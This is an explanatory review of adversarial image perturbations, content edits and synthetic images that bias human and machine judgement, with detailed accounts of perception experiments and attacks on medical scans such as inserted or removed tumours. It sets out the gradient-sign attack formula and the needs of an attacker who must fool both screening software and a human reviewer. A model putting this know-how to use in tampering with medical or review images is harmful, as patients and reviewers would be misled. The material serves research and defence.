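# Images that manipulate human observers: risks for misinformation, surveillance and human review

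## What does it mean for an image to manipulate the person looking at it?

A manipulated image is one that somebody has altered or fabricated to lead whoever judges it to a chosen conclusion. The old method is retouching by hand, but neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples, have added new ones. Some of these change an image so slightly that a viewer might mistake the change for noise. Manipulation matters most where an institution relies on human review, meaning any step at which a person judges an image before a decision takes effect. Engineers also call this having a human in the loop. A program has often screened the image first.

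In German breast screening, for example, radiographers take four X-ray images of each woman, and two radiologists read them independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists at 12 screening sites could choose to use a viewer with built-in AI software between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tags the examinations it scores as least suspicious "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It shows nothing at first for those it scores as most suspicious. If the radiologist then calls one of these unsuspicious, an alert named the safety net marks a region of the image, and the radiologist has to accept or reject the suggestion. A radiologist still reads every examination, including the ones tagged normal. Other programmes rely more on the software's score.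 In the MASAI trial in Sweden, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read the images.

If somebody altered a mammogram before either the software or the radiologist received it, the change might cause an error in the software's score, the radiologist's reading, or both. The result depends a good deal on the kind of alteration, and the least familiar kind comes from research on image classifiers.

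### Perturbations and the gradient

An image classifier is a program that takes the numbers making up a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, with labels such as panda, gibbon and school bus. A colour picture holds three numbers for each pixel, the strengths of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until it gives a high probability to the right label for most of its training pictures.

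In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) begin their explanation by noting that raising the red in a single pixel slightly shifts all of the classifier's probabilities. The gradient lists how fast the output would rise or fall if each number in the picture went up a little, and a computer can work out the whole list at once with the same calculation used in training. Someone who wants a wrong answer can then nudge every pixel value in whichever direction favours it, work out the gradient again, and repeat. They can aim for one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted attack).

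A perturbation budget keeps the altered image close to the original. The budget is usually a cap, written ε, on how much any one pixel value may change, so with ε = 2, a value of 100 can become anything from 98 to 102. It can instead limit the total change over all pixel values, measured by the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). An ℓ2 budget lets a few pixels change a lot if most barely change. Neither number measures what a person would notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a viewer but is, for most pictures, a large one by any such measure.

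It is odd that tiny changes should work at all. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier return a label of their choosing, and gave the resulting pictures the name "adversarial examples". A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Move each of the n pixel values by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the weights have average size m, the total moves by

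ε × m × n.

No pixel value changes by more than ε, but the total effect of the aligned changes grows with the number of values, n. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values, so many negligible changes add up to a large one. Random noise of the same strength has a much smaller effect because its changes mostly cancel out. If the weights are all of equal size, the typical effect of noise grows only with the square root of n, so for a picture of this size the aligned change is nearly 390 times as strong.

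Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave enough like one for a single step to succeed:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

Here x is the original picture, J is the classifier's error on the correct label, ∇ₓJ is the gradient of that error with respect to the pixel values, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes this method as built for speed. Taking several smaller steps under the same cap gives better results.

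### Why people seemed immune

For years, most researchers assumed that perturbations of this sort could not affect human viewers. One reason was that making them requires the classifier's weights, and nobody has the equivalent for a brain. Another was that people find no meaningful structure in a typical perturbation, even when it is magnified until it is visible.

The assumption also became part of the definition of an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces the subject with pairs of pictures that look identical to people, and *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) defines the changes as intended to be "imperceptible or harmless to a human observer". Under such a definition, an adversarial example for people cannot exist, whatever experiments find.

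Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake. They note that it need not be invisible or make the machine disagree with people. Some famous examples are invisible, such as the perturbation that made one classifier label a panda a "gibbon", which was too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. However, when Gilmer and colleagues looked in 2018 for a real product or service whose attacker would need an undetectable change, they could not find a compelling one.

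If manipulating a viewer means causing a mistake, identifying manipulation requires knowing the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues use the label that people give the unaltered picture, and they assume that a small perturbation doesn't change the true answer. This works as long as viewers with plenty of time still see the original subject. If they didn't, it would be hard to say whether the picture had fooled them or had become a picture of something else. Elsayed and colleagues concede that studying unhurried viewers would require a better standard of truth than human labelling.

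There was also a positive reason to doubt that humans are immune. Szegedy and colleagues had found that images designed to fool one network often fool another with a different design or different training data. Transfer is the effect of a perturbation designed on one model upon a different model, or upon people. Because of transfer, an attacker can sometimes succeed without the target's weights. Elsayed and colleagues also noticed that perturbations built to work on many models, or from many viewpoints, sometimes come to look like the thing they imitate. For example, a cat altered to register as a computer takes on computer-like features. If a perturbation could transfer from one network to another, it might also transfer to a person, and they then tested this on volunteers.

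### Four kinds of alteration

A perturbation is a change to an image's pixel values, computed with a model to push a judgement in a chosen direction. It leaves the original subject in place. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) gives the example of a vase of flowers that a network labels "cat" after the change. A person still sees a vase, so if the perturbation manipulates that person at all, it does so by biasing their judgement of a picture whose subject they still recognise.

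A content edit adds, removes or replaces something the image shows. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes software that adds signs of lung cancer to a CT scan or removes them, by regenerating a small block of the scan with a network trained on diseased or healthy tissue respectively. A radiologist can see the altered scan accurately and still report a tumour that the patient does not have.

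Presentation edits fall between these. They alter lighting, background, framing or colour but keep the subject the same. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) use an image-editing model to restyle photographs of products, houses and hotel rooms, and computer-generated pictures of job candidates. Over several rounds, they keep the versions that a vision-language model (a model that handles both pictures and text) prefers when choosing between two. They say that these edits are not adversarial perturbations, since a viewer can see the changes. As with perturbations, though, a search procedure picks the edits because they shift a stated choice, such as which product to buy. The boundary with content edits is unclear because the method also permits changes to "contextual props", and if an edit adds a bowl of fruit to a hotel room, the image shows something that was never there.

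A synthetic image is generated whole, without an original photograph or scan. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used two general-purpose image models to generate chest X-rays showing a given disease. In one condition, the models received only a text description, so the images were synthetic in this strict sense. In the other, they also received a real, normal X-ray from a different patient of the same sex and similar age, so the images were closer to content edits.

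An image can manipulate viewers by giving them false evidence or by changing how they interpret what they see. Content edits and synthetic images do the first, and viewers may interpret the false evidence correctly. Perturbations leave the content recognisable and, if they work, do the second. Presentation edits do some of each. For example, better lighting can make a house look more appealing without misrepresenting its size. Evidence that people fall for one kind of manipulation is weak evidence that they fall for another.

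### Who makes the mistake

When a machine and a person both judge an image, an alteration can mislead either or both. Gilmer and colleagues describe a case in which only the machine is misled. Someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, and must get past software that compares streams with the original. Cropping the picture or adding a wide border may be enough. The viewers notice the change but do not care. A human reviewer would recognise the match immediately, which is the basic argument for having a person check after the machine.

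In other cases only the person errs. Elsayed and colleagues raise the possibility of a politician's photograph being altered so that voters find the face unusually untrustworthy. This doesn't require software to give a wrong answer, and there may be no software involved. Where there is, it can help catch the person's error. In the German screening arrangement, a mammogram that looked normal to the radiologist but that the software scored as highly suspicious would trigger the safety net.

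Having both a person and a machine check an image loses much of its value when they make correlated errors, meaning that they tend to be wrong about the same images. If the software labels an altered mammogram "normal" and the radiologist agrees, no alert appears. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an intruder at a checkpoint with a face-recognition camera and a guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which gets past both, to patterned glasses that defeat only the camera. The tampered CT scans of Mirsky and colleagues likewise put the same false evidence in front of the radiologist and the screening software.

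A perturbation can also affect a person indirectly, through a machine. Some MRI scanners use a neural network to reconstruct the picture from raw measurements. The 2026 MRI study mentioned above computes tiny distortions of the input that make such a network produce features that are not in the body. A doctor who read the result would see false content, although the attacker changed only a barely visible pattern in the network's input.

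### What an attacker needs

Manipulations differ first in whether the person making them controls the image file or only the scene in front of the camera. Someone who controls the file can set every pixel value. A person posting a picture to a social network has that control from the start, while someone tampering with a hospital scan has to get at the file between the scanner and the diagnosis. A provenance record, which is signed data attached to an image showing where it came from and whether it has since been changed, is meant to expose this second kind of tampering. Someone who controls only the scene has much less control over the final image. A traveller facing a camera can change their clothes or make-up or wear a mask, but the effect has to work under whatever lighting and angle the camera provides. A pixel budget, which limits how far an image may depart from the original, means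 little here because there is no original picture.

The attacker also needs knowledge of the target. For machines, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, made with little or no knowledge beyond perhaps the ability to submit inputs and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. If the attacker must mislead a human reviewer as well, they also need to know what question the reviewer has to answer, which answers are available and how long the reviewer has to look. Much of the evidence about perturbations comes from forced-choice experiments, in which participants must pick one of a few given answers. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that agreement between people and networks depends heavily on which answers the experimenter offers. A perturbation that makes people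 more likely to choose "cat" over "dog" may not help an attacker mislead a moderator who is choosing between "remove" and "leave up".

The last requirement is a way to predict how people will respond, which is the hardest requirement to meet for perturbations. An attacker can't get a gradient from the brain, so they have to compute one on a substitute model and hope that the resulting perturbation also works on people. Elsayed and colleagues used ten classifiers together, each with an added layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. Another option is a robust model, a classifier trained on perturbed images so that small perturbations rarely change its answer. According to *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), perturbations designed on robust models seem to affect human perception in a way that those designed on ordinary networks do not. *Synthesizing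 Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) fits networks to people's recorded answers, so that the models reflect how judgements differ between individual viewers.

Presentation edits also need a stand-in for the human viewer, but it can be cruder. Cherep and colleagues used a commercial vision-language model to judge each round. For content edits and synthetic images, the attacker needs no theory of perception, only a generator that can make a false tumour look real and a reader with no particular reason to doubt the scan. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, an article for clinicians on deepfakes, notes that expert reading in medicine depends on a setting where images are normally authentic.

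## Can a small change to an image bias what people see?

A small change to an image can slightly bias what people see. In the experiments described here, perturbations designed on ordinary networks moved people's answers by a few percentage points in the direction the networks predicted. The effect appears when people see a picture only briefly, or when they must say which of two nearly identical pictures looks more like something neither shows. The effect is much harder to find when people can look for as long as they like and only have to say what the picture is. Perturbations designed on robust models have much larger effects.

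### A glimpse of a perturbed picture

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures used to train and test classifiers. In each session, participants chose between one pair of answers: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. They sat 61 cm from a screen in a dim room and looked at a cross in the middle. A picture about 15 cm wide then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. Participants pressed one of two buttons to answer.

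Elsayed and colleagues kept the viewing time short for two reasons. First, people make some mistakes after a glimpse even with unaltered pictures, so a small influence can show up as extra mistakes. Second, short viewing should make people behave more like the networks in the study, which pass a picture through their layers once, from first to last. The brain also sends signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, but a short exposure leaves little time for this feedback, and the random patterns, which psychologists call a mask, limit it further.

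They designed the perturbations with the same aim. They put a blurring layer in front of each of their ten networks so that the method could not rely on detail a viewer would miss. Based on measurements of the macaque visual system, the layer kept the centre of the picture sharp and blurred it towards the edges. They set ε to 32, an eighth of the brightness scale, which is a large enough change for participants to notice on the screen.

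Almost any added pattern makes a picture harder to read, so finding more mistakes on perturbed pictures than on clean ones would prove little. The control images therefore used the same photographs with each perturbation turned upside down. A flipped perturbation contains the same changes in the same amounts, but they no longer line up with what the picture shows, which makes it nearly harmless to networks. On two networks kept aside for testing, flipped perturbations changed the answers for fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while upright ones succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time.

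Most people did worse with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones: 22 of the 35 who sorted cats from dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. If people were only struggling with noise, they should have done equally badly with both. The average difference was clear for the pets and vegetables and borderline for the spiders and snakes. Veerabadran and colleagues, who republished these data as their first experiment, put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

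The flipped control doesn't rule out the possibility that the perturbation only hides the cat. An upright perturbation lines up with the picture, so it may hide the cat's identifying features better than a flipped one does, for instance by breaking up the cat's outline. With only two buttons, a participant who can't make out a cat may well press "dog", which would look like successful steering even if the picture looked nothing like a dog.

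To close this gap, Elsayed and colleagues added a condition in which both answers were wrong. A participant sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane perturbed towards one or the other, with a slightly larger budget (ε = 40). Merely hiding the aeroplane would favour neither answer, and a preference for the "dog" button would not matter because half of the pictures were perturbed each way. In all three groups, people chose the targeted answer more than half the time. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. It came mainly from quick responses and was no longer reliable among the slowest third.

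Good evidence shows that a perturbation can steer a hurried person between two wrong answers, and that it can cause mistakes when the right answer is available. There is weaker evidence that it causes those mistakes by steering people rather than by hiding the subject of the image, because no single condition tested both effects at once.

### What happens when people look for longer

The 2018 study has little data on long viewing, which it assessed through an email survey of 13 participants after the experiment. Its best-known example is a photograph of a spider perturbed towards "snake". In a talk about the work, *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) said that about 70% of people who glimpsed this picture answered "snake", but that anyone given time would call it a spider. Elsayed and colleagues say that typical pictures from the experiment did not fool people who had unlimited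 time. They show one cat that still looks rather like a dog on long inspection, but they chose it because the original cat already resembled a dog, and they did not use it in the experiment.

They suggest two explanations. Feedback in the brain may correct the error, in which case people with enough time are more robust than networks. Or people with time may be just as easy to fool, but only with perturbations designed on a system that also has feedback. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and the second would be much less reassuring.

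Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task online with about 50 people and no time limit. Participants made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the flipped controls, so the difference remained even without time pressure. However, the researchers do not present this as proof that the perturbations steered anyone, because at ε = 32 the changes are large enough to cover details that distinguish a cat from a dog. They accept that this may also explain part of the original result.

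### Two pictures side by side

To study smaller perturbations, the researchers had to change the task. Elsayed explained that when people have unlimited time to name what a single picture shows, they almost always name its real subject, so a weak influence doesn't affect their answers enough to be detected. The researchers instead asked people to compare two versions of the same photograph. Since both versions show the same thing, the subject gives people no reason to choose one over the other.

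Veerabadran and colleagues ran three main experiments in this way (Experiments 2 to 4), with 389, 396 and 389 people recruited online. Each participant judged 104 pairs, including eight with an obvious answer to catch people who were not paying attention. Each pair stayed on the screen until the participant chose. The researchers designed the perturbations using six networks, with ε at 2, 4, 8 or 16. During the design, they randomly rotated, shrank and shifted the picture so that the result would not depend on anyone's screen or viewing distance.

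In Experiment 2, people were asked about an object that was already in the photograph. They saw two versions of the same cat photograph side by side, one perturbed to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one, and said which was more cat-like. A simple possible explanation for the result is that one perturbation sharpened the cat and the other blurred it.

Experiment 3 used photographs of things other than cats, such as an omelette, so sharpening the subject would not make it look more like a cat. One version of each photograph had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right. Mirroring kept the perturbation's strength and texture but broke its match with the picture. However, a perturbation that fits the picture might also be easier to notice, and someone with no idea which omelette is more cat-like might pick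 the one that looks odd.

*Comparing human and machine visual perception* (Veerabadran, 2024) reports a test of whether people chose the perturbed picture because it looked distorted. The test used the "cat" pairs at ε = 16 and three separate groups of 50 people. The first group, asked which picture was more cat-like, chose the perturbed one 10 to 18 percentage points above an even split. The second group, asked which was more distorted, also chose the perturbed one, by 9 to 17 points, so choosing by distortion could have produced the whole effect. The third group, asked which was more like a truck, made choices no different from chance. If people had been picking the more distorted picture, they would have picked it for "truck" as well.

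Experiment 4 built the same idea into its main design. Participants saw two versions of an image, one altered towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks they judged which looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. A fixed preference for the sharper or stranger version would cancel out across the two questions, but participants' answers changed with the question. The question is still peculiar, and people may have understood it in different ways, but that seems more likely to obscure a real effect than to create one in the predicted direction.

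The three experiments had similar results. The table gives Veerabadran's 95% confidence intervals for how often people chose the version that the networks favoured. Guessing would give 50%.

| Largest change to any pixel value (ε) | Experiment 2: towards the subject v away from it | Experiment 3: towards a target v mirrored | Experiment 4: towards one target v towards another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51–53% | 51–53% | 51–53% |
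| 4 | 52–54% | 54–56% | 51–54% |
| 8 | 53–56% | 55–58% | 54–56% |
| 16 | 55–57% | 57–60% | 55–58% |

### How small the effect is

At ε = 2, people in Experiment 4 made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, while a network that wasn't used to design the perturbations made it on 85.3%. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were coin tosses, it determined about 4 choices in 100 for people and 71 in 100 for the network. Inattention accounts for a little of the difference, since a participant who isn't looking will make the predicted choice half the time. Veerabadran and colleagues think most of it reflects real differences between people and networks, such as the feedback in human vision and the much richer experience people learn from.

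An effect of this size can't be detected in any one person. If the four budgets were used equally often, each participant made 24 scored choices at ε = 2, so an effect of two percentage points amounts to about half a choice per person. The result is statistically reliable because nearly 400 people took part in each experiment.

The effect also varied widely between targets. In Experiment 3, people chose the predicted picture 62% of the time when the target was "cat" but only 52% when it was "dog", averaged over all four budgets. In Experiment 4, the rate was 58% for elephant against clock and 51% for sheep against chair.

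The effect in Experiment 4 may depend on how different the two categories are, since all four pairs set an animal against a manufactured object. In an earlier version of the study, Elsayed had paired "cat" with "dog" and found only a slight, unreliable tendency in the predicted direction. Elsayed guessed that the two animals share too many features. If so, these perturbations may convey only general features, such as fur or straight edges, and an attacker could not expect to steer people between two similar answers.

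Veerabadran and colleagues found only a weak relation between how strongly each picture biased people and how strongly it biased a network that had not helped to design the perturbations. The correlations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that people and the network rank the pictures identically. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the human ranking. However, each picture received only about two dozen answers, and chance variation in so few answers would lower the correlations, so the true relation is probably somewhat stronger.

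In Experiment 5, Veerabadran and colleagues tested which kind of network produces the most effective perturbations. Convolutional networks detect small local patterns across the whole picture, while self-attention networks can directly relate distant parts of it. When the researchers repeated Experiment 4 with each kind, people made the predicted choice 51.5% of the time for convolutional networks and 52.5% for self-attention networks, a difference that could be due to chance. They then showed 396 people images perturbed by each kind of network, side by side at ε = 16, and asked which looked more like the target. People chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance.

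The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose the version with more edges, although the correlation was only 0.16. This fits an informal observation by Elsayed and colleagues in 2018 that their perturbations seemed to work by breaking up or strengthening edges, altering textures and exploiting dark areas. But the side-by-side test had no equivalent of the "truck" question, so some participants may have just preferred the picture with more visible structure.

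### Why "which looks more cat-like?" is a different question from "what is this?"

Asking people to compare two images can reveal an influence far too weak to change what they think they are looking at. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a viewer's visual system registers an omelette as 1% cat-like and a perturbed copy as 1.1%. The viewer will say that both pictures show an omelette. But if asked which is more cat-like, the viewer has nothing else to go on and will choose the perturbed copy slightly more often than not.

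The evidence fits this account. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single perturbed pictures, the participants made relatively few errors, even at ε = 16. According to Elsayed and Mozer, participants in the comparison task typically felt that their choices were arbitrary, and they did not report seeing cats in omelettes.

This is the most important limit on the findings for human review. Reviewers usually face something closer to the naming question, because they see one picture without a near-identical one to compare it with. A weak perturbation could still change their answer if the picture was already ambiguous, like the cat that resembled a dog. But most of the photographs in these experiments had an obvious subject, so the results don't show how people would name an ambiguous one. The experiments also tested only categories of object, not whether a perturbation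 could make a politician's face look less trustworthy.

### The dispute over guessing what a machine will answer

A separate line of research began with pictures that look meaningless. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) noted that researchers kept calling such pictures unrecognisable to people but had not checked whether they were. Zhou and Firestone ran eight online experiments with 1,800 participants. In most of the experiments, participants were told that a machine had labelled each picture, sometimes surprisingly, and were asked to guess the machine's label.

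Five of the experiments used "fooling images", which are synthetic images that a program has adjusted until a network labels them as a familiar object with high confidence. For example, the network labels a set of cross-hatched red lines as a baseball and a golden blob as a bagel. The other three experiments used visible perturbations: altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces.

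Given 48 fooling images and two labels to choose from for each, participants picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them beat chance. When they could choose from all 48 labels for every image, 88% still beat chance. With the same 48 labels, 90% beat chance when asked only "What is this?", with no mention of machines. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks must rely on at least some of the same features.

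Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers, psychologists at the University of Bristol, disagreed in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). Their first objection was to how Zhou and Firestone counted agreement. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine, just like one with 48. The Bristol team calculated that blindfolded people would show about 45% agreement by this method. On average, people gave the network's label for only about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the pictures.

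People's agreement with the network also varied from picture to picture. A few pictures, such as one of a chain-link fence, looked like their labels. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 pictures. For about three-quarters of the pictures, people most often chose a different label from the network's.

Their second objection was that people were eliminating bad options by colour or shape. Dujmović and colleagues tested this by showing 200 participants ten of the pictures with four labels for each. For half the participants, the three wrong labels were random, and this group agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The other half chose between labels that all suited the picture. For example, the labels for a glowing orange curve that the network classified as a volcano were volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. Agreement in this group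 was 28.5%. The network's confidence was still above 99% with a thousand labels available.

Other choices by the experimenter mattered just as much. Networks label many different fooling images "penguin" with equal confidence. When Dujmović and colleagues swapped the most penguin-like images for the least penguin-like, and made the same swap in nine other categories, people's agreement with the networks dropped from well above chance to below it. They also generated images resembling television static, and people matched none of them to its label at a rate above chance. Using images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks made no difference. When the competing labels were plausible, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than they would have by guessing.

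Zhou and Firestone were more careful than their title suggests. They doubted that people truly recognised most of these pictures, and they distinguished looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. They also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda photograph.

Both sides can accept that people often pick the machine's label when the alternatives are poor. The Bristol experiments contradict the stronger claim that people and networks recognise these pictures in much the same way. They also rule out using the 98% and 90% figures to measure how easily people are fooled. Those figures count participants who did better than chance, and most of these participants were trying to predict a machine's answer.

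The findings of Elsayed, Veerabadran and their colleagues hold up better against these criticisms, partly because most of the dispute concerns synthetic images with no real subject. Dujmović and colleagues accept the effect in the 2018 experiment as real but small, noting that human accuracy fell by less than 10% while networks misclassified the same pictures with high confidence. The objection that people were using obvious colours and shapes to eliminate options is also less convincing for the 2023 comparisons, because both pictures in a pair show the same scene and people's choices changed with the question. The point about alternatives still applies, however, because a bias between "cat" and "truck" does not guarantee one between "cat" and "dog", and the early pilot suggests there may not be one.

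### Do people and networks divide up pictures in the same way?

People and networks may still draw the line between two categories in different places, even if some perturbations influence both. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for such places using four robust models. They used an image generator to make 1,008 images, each tuned so that one model confidently gave one answer, such as "lion", and another model gave a different one, such as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers with no time limit.

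On images built to make two models disagree, each of the four models matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be close to 50%, because whenever a person agrees with one model in a pair, the other is wrong. But none of the four did noticeably better than its rivals. The majority view of the other participants predicted an individual's choice about 85% of the time, so people were not guessing.

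A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had no role in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap may well be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these images were selected to be difficult. The models predict human answers well above chance, even on images chosen to make models disagree, but they are wrong often enough that an attacker who tested an image only on a model could not be confident of how people would respond.

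## How strong can the effect become?

With a robust model and a large enough budget, a perturbation can change what most people say a picture shows. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, a 2023 NeurIPS paper by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides the main evidence. An earlier version was titled *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. ("Robustified ANNs" are robust artificial neural networks.) At a high budget, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original subject. The smallest perturbations in the side-by-side comparisons moved people's choices from 50% to only 52%. The perturbations behind the 90% figure are also much larger, so it is reasonable to ask whether the picture still shows its original subject.

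### Nine answers instead of two

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo recruited 119 people online. On each trial, a photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds at a size of about 6 cm for someone sitting 60 cm from the screen. A blank grey screen followed, without the mask of random patterns that Elsayed and colleagues had used. Participants then chose, with no time limit, from nine randomly arranged buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

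Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle, and an attentive person should always get these right. The researchers used mistakes on these trials to estimate how often each participant pressed buttons at random, and corrected the scores for it. The correction made little difference, because the average rate of random pressing was 4.9% and at least half of the participants showed none.

The researchers designed the perturbations on four versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. One was an ordinary network, and the other three were robust models trained on pictures perturbed with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For one set of pictures, the perturbation only had to push the model away from the right answer. For another set, the researchers perturbed each photograph towards each of the eight wrong answers separately.

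The most effective perturbations came from the robust model trained with a budget of 3. The table compares them with other changes of the same size (an ℓ2 budget of 30).

| Change to the photograph | What people answered |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6% of answers were wrong |
| Random noise | 13.4% of answers were wrong |
| Blend with a photograph of the target category | The target no more often than for unaltered photographs |
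| Perturbation designed on the ordinary network | Few extra errors, and no shift towards the target |
| Perturbation designed on the robust model | With no target, about 90% of answers left the original category; with a target, about 60% of answers named it |

Guessing would have produced the target 11% of the time. The 90% and 60% figures come from different sets of pictures, so they do not mean that 60 of every 90 changed answers went to the target.

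The other rows rule out some simple explanations. If the perturbations worked by making the pictures harder to see, random noise of the same size should have caused far more errors than it did. Faintly superimposing a real dog on a frog isn't enough to produce the effect either. Under this budget, a blend can move less than a quarter of the way from one typical photograph to another.

The targeted effect also occurred with photographs from outside the original collection. People chose the target 55% of the time when the starting picture was an arbitrary photograph from the internet or social media, and 51% when it showed one of the nine categories and came from a different collection. The method also worked for new targets such as koalas and lobsters, though less well on average.

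Longer viewing did not protect people within the range tested. The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports a follow-up at a budget of 20, in which pictures stayed on the screen for between 17 and 800 milliseconds. The rate at which people chose a category other than the original was largely stable, even at the longest times. In the 2018 experiment, by contrast, the effect came mainly from quick responses. The follow-up used only perturbations without a target, and it doesn't show what somebody would conclude after studying a picture for a minute.

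The experiment also required participants to choose one of nine answers. This makes the result much more convincing than a choice between two would, since a person who just failed to recognise the frog would rarely choose the intended answer. But participants could not answer "a frog with something odd about it" or "this picture looks altered", and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo did not ask them whether anything seemed wrong. A reviewer at work can usually reject a picture, ask for another or pass it to a colleague.

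### How large is a budget of 30?

The number 30 is hard to picture because it describes a total over the whole image. The photographs were 224 pixels on a side, so each had 150,528 values, which the researchers measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If a perturbation changes every value by the same amount, that amount is

30 ÷ √150,528 ≈ 0.077.

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this is about 20 levels, or 8% of the full range.

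The same calculation, done in reverse, converts the per-value caps in the side-by-side comparisons into limits on the total ℓ2 change. At this resolution, the smallest cap, ε = 2, limits the total to 3, and the largest, ε = 16, limits it to 24. The budget of 30 was therefore about ten times the lower limit and about a quarter larger than the upper one.

A perturbation with this ℓ2 budget that alters only a tenth of the values can change each by about 62 levels, which is enough to draw a clear outline or darken an eye. A cap of ε = 16 limits each change to 16 levels. However, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo also tried capping the change to each value and judged by eye that the resulting pictures were comparable, so concentrating the changes in a few values is probably not the main reason for the strong effect.

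Changes of this size are visible. Elsayed and colleagues found that people could notice a perturbation capped at 32 levels, and an average change of 20 levels arranged into the features of an animal should be at least as easy to see. A person who reports a dog where there used to be a frog has seen the change, but may not realise that somebody altered the picture. A reviewer normally sees only the altered version, and the experiment provides no evidence on how often people would find such a picture suspicious.

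Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo nevertheless describe the budget as small because random noise within it barely affects people and the typical distance between two unrelated photographs in their collection is about 130. On this view, a picture that people call a frog is close to one that people call a dog, and the researchers call the short route between them a "wormhole". "Close" is a fair description only if ℓ2 distance is related to what a picture shows.

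### Why the choice of model matters

Perturbations designed on the ordinary network had the same budget and almost no effect, so size alone cannot explain the result. The usual explanation is that the two kinds of network rely on different features. A network trained only on clean photographs can use faint, fine-grained patterns that correlate with a label. Altering these patterns changes the network's answer but not a person's, because people don't use them. During robust training, perturbations disrupt these patterns, so the network has to rely on features that are harder to disturb, such as the outline of a head. Changing a robust network's answer therefore means changing features that people also use.

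Recordings from monkeys support this account. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) used electrodes to record from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object recognition system, in two macaques. They fitted an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one to the responses of individual recording sites. Both models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in steps, each meant to raise or lower a site's activity by a set amount.

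The robust model did much better than the ordinary one at this second task. In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and actual activity averaged 0.86 for the robust model and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In the second monkey, the averages were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust model's alterations tended to emphasise the contours of faces, while the ordinary model's tended to emphasise textures such as hair and fur.

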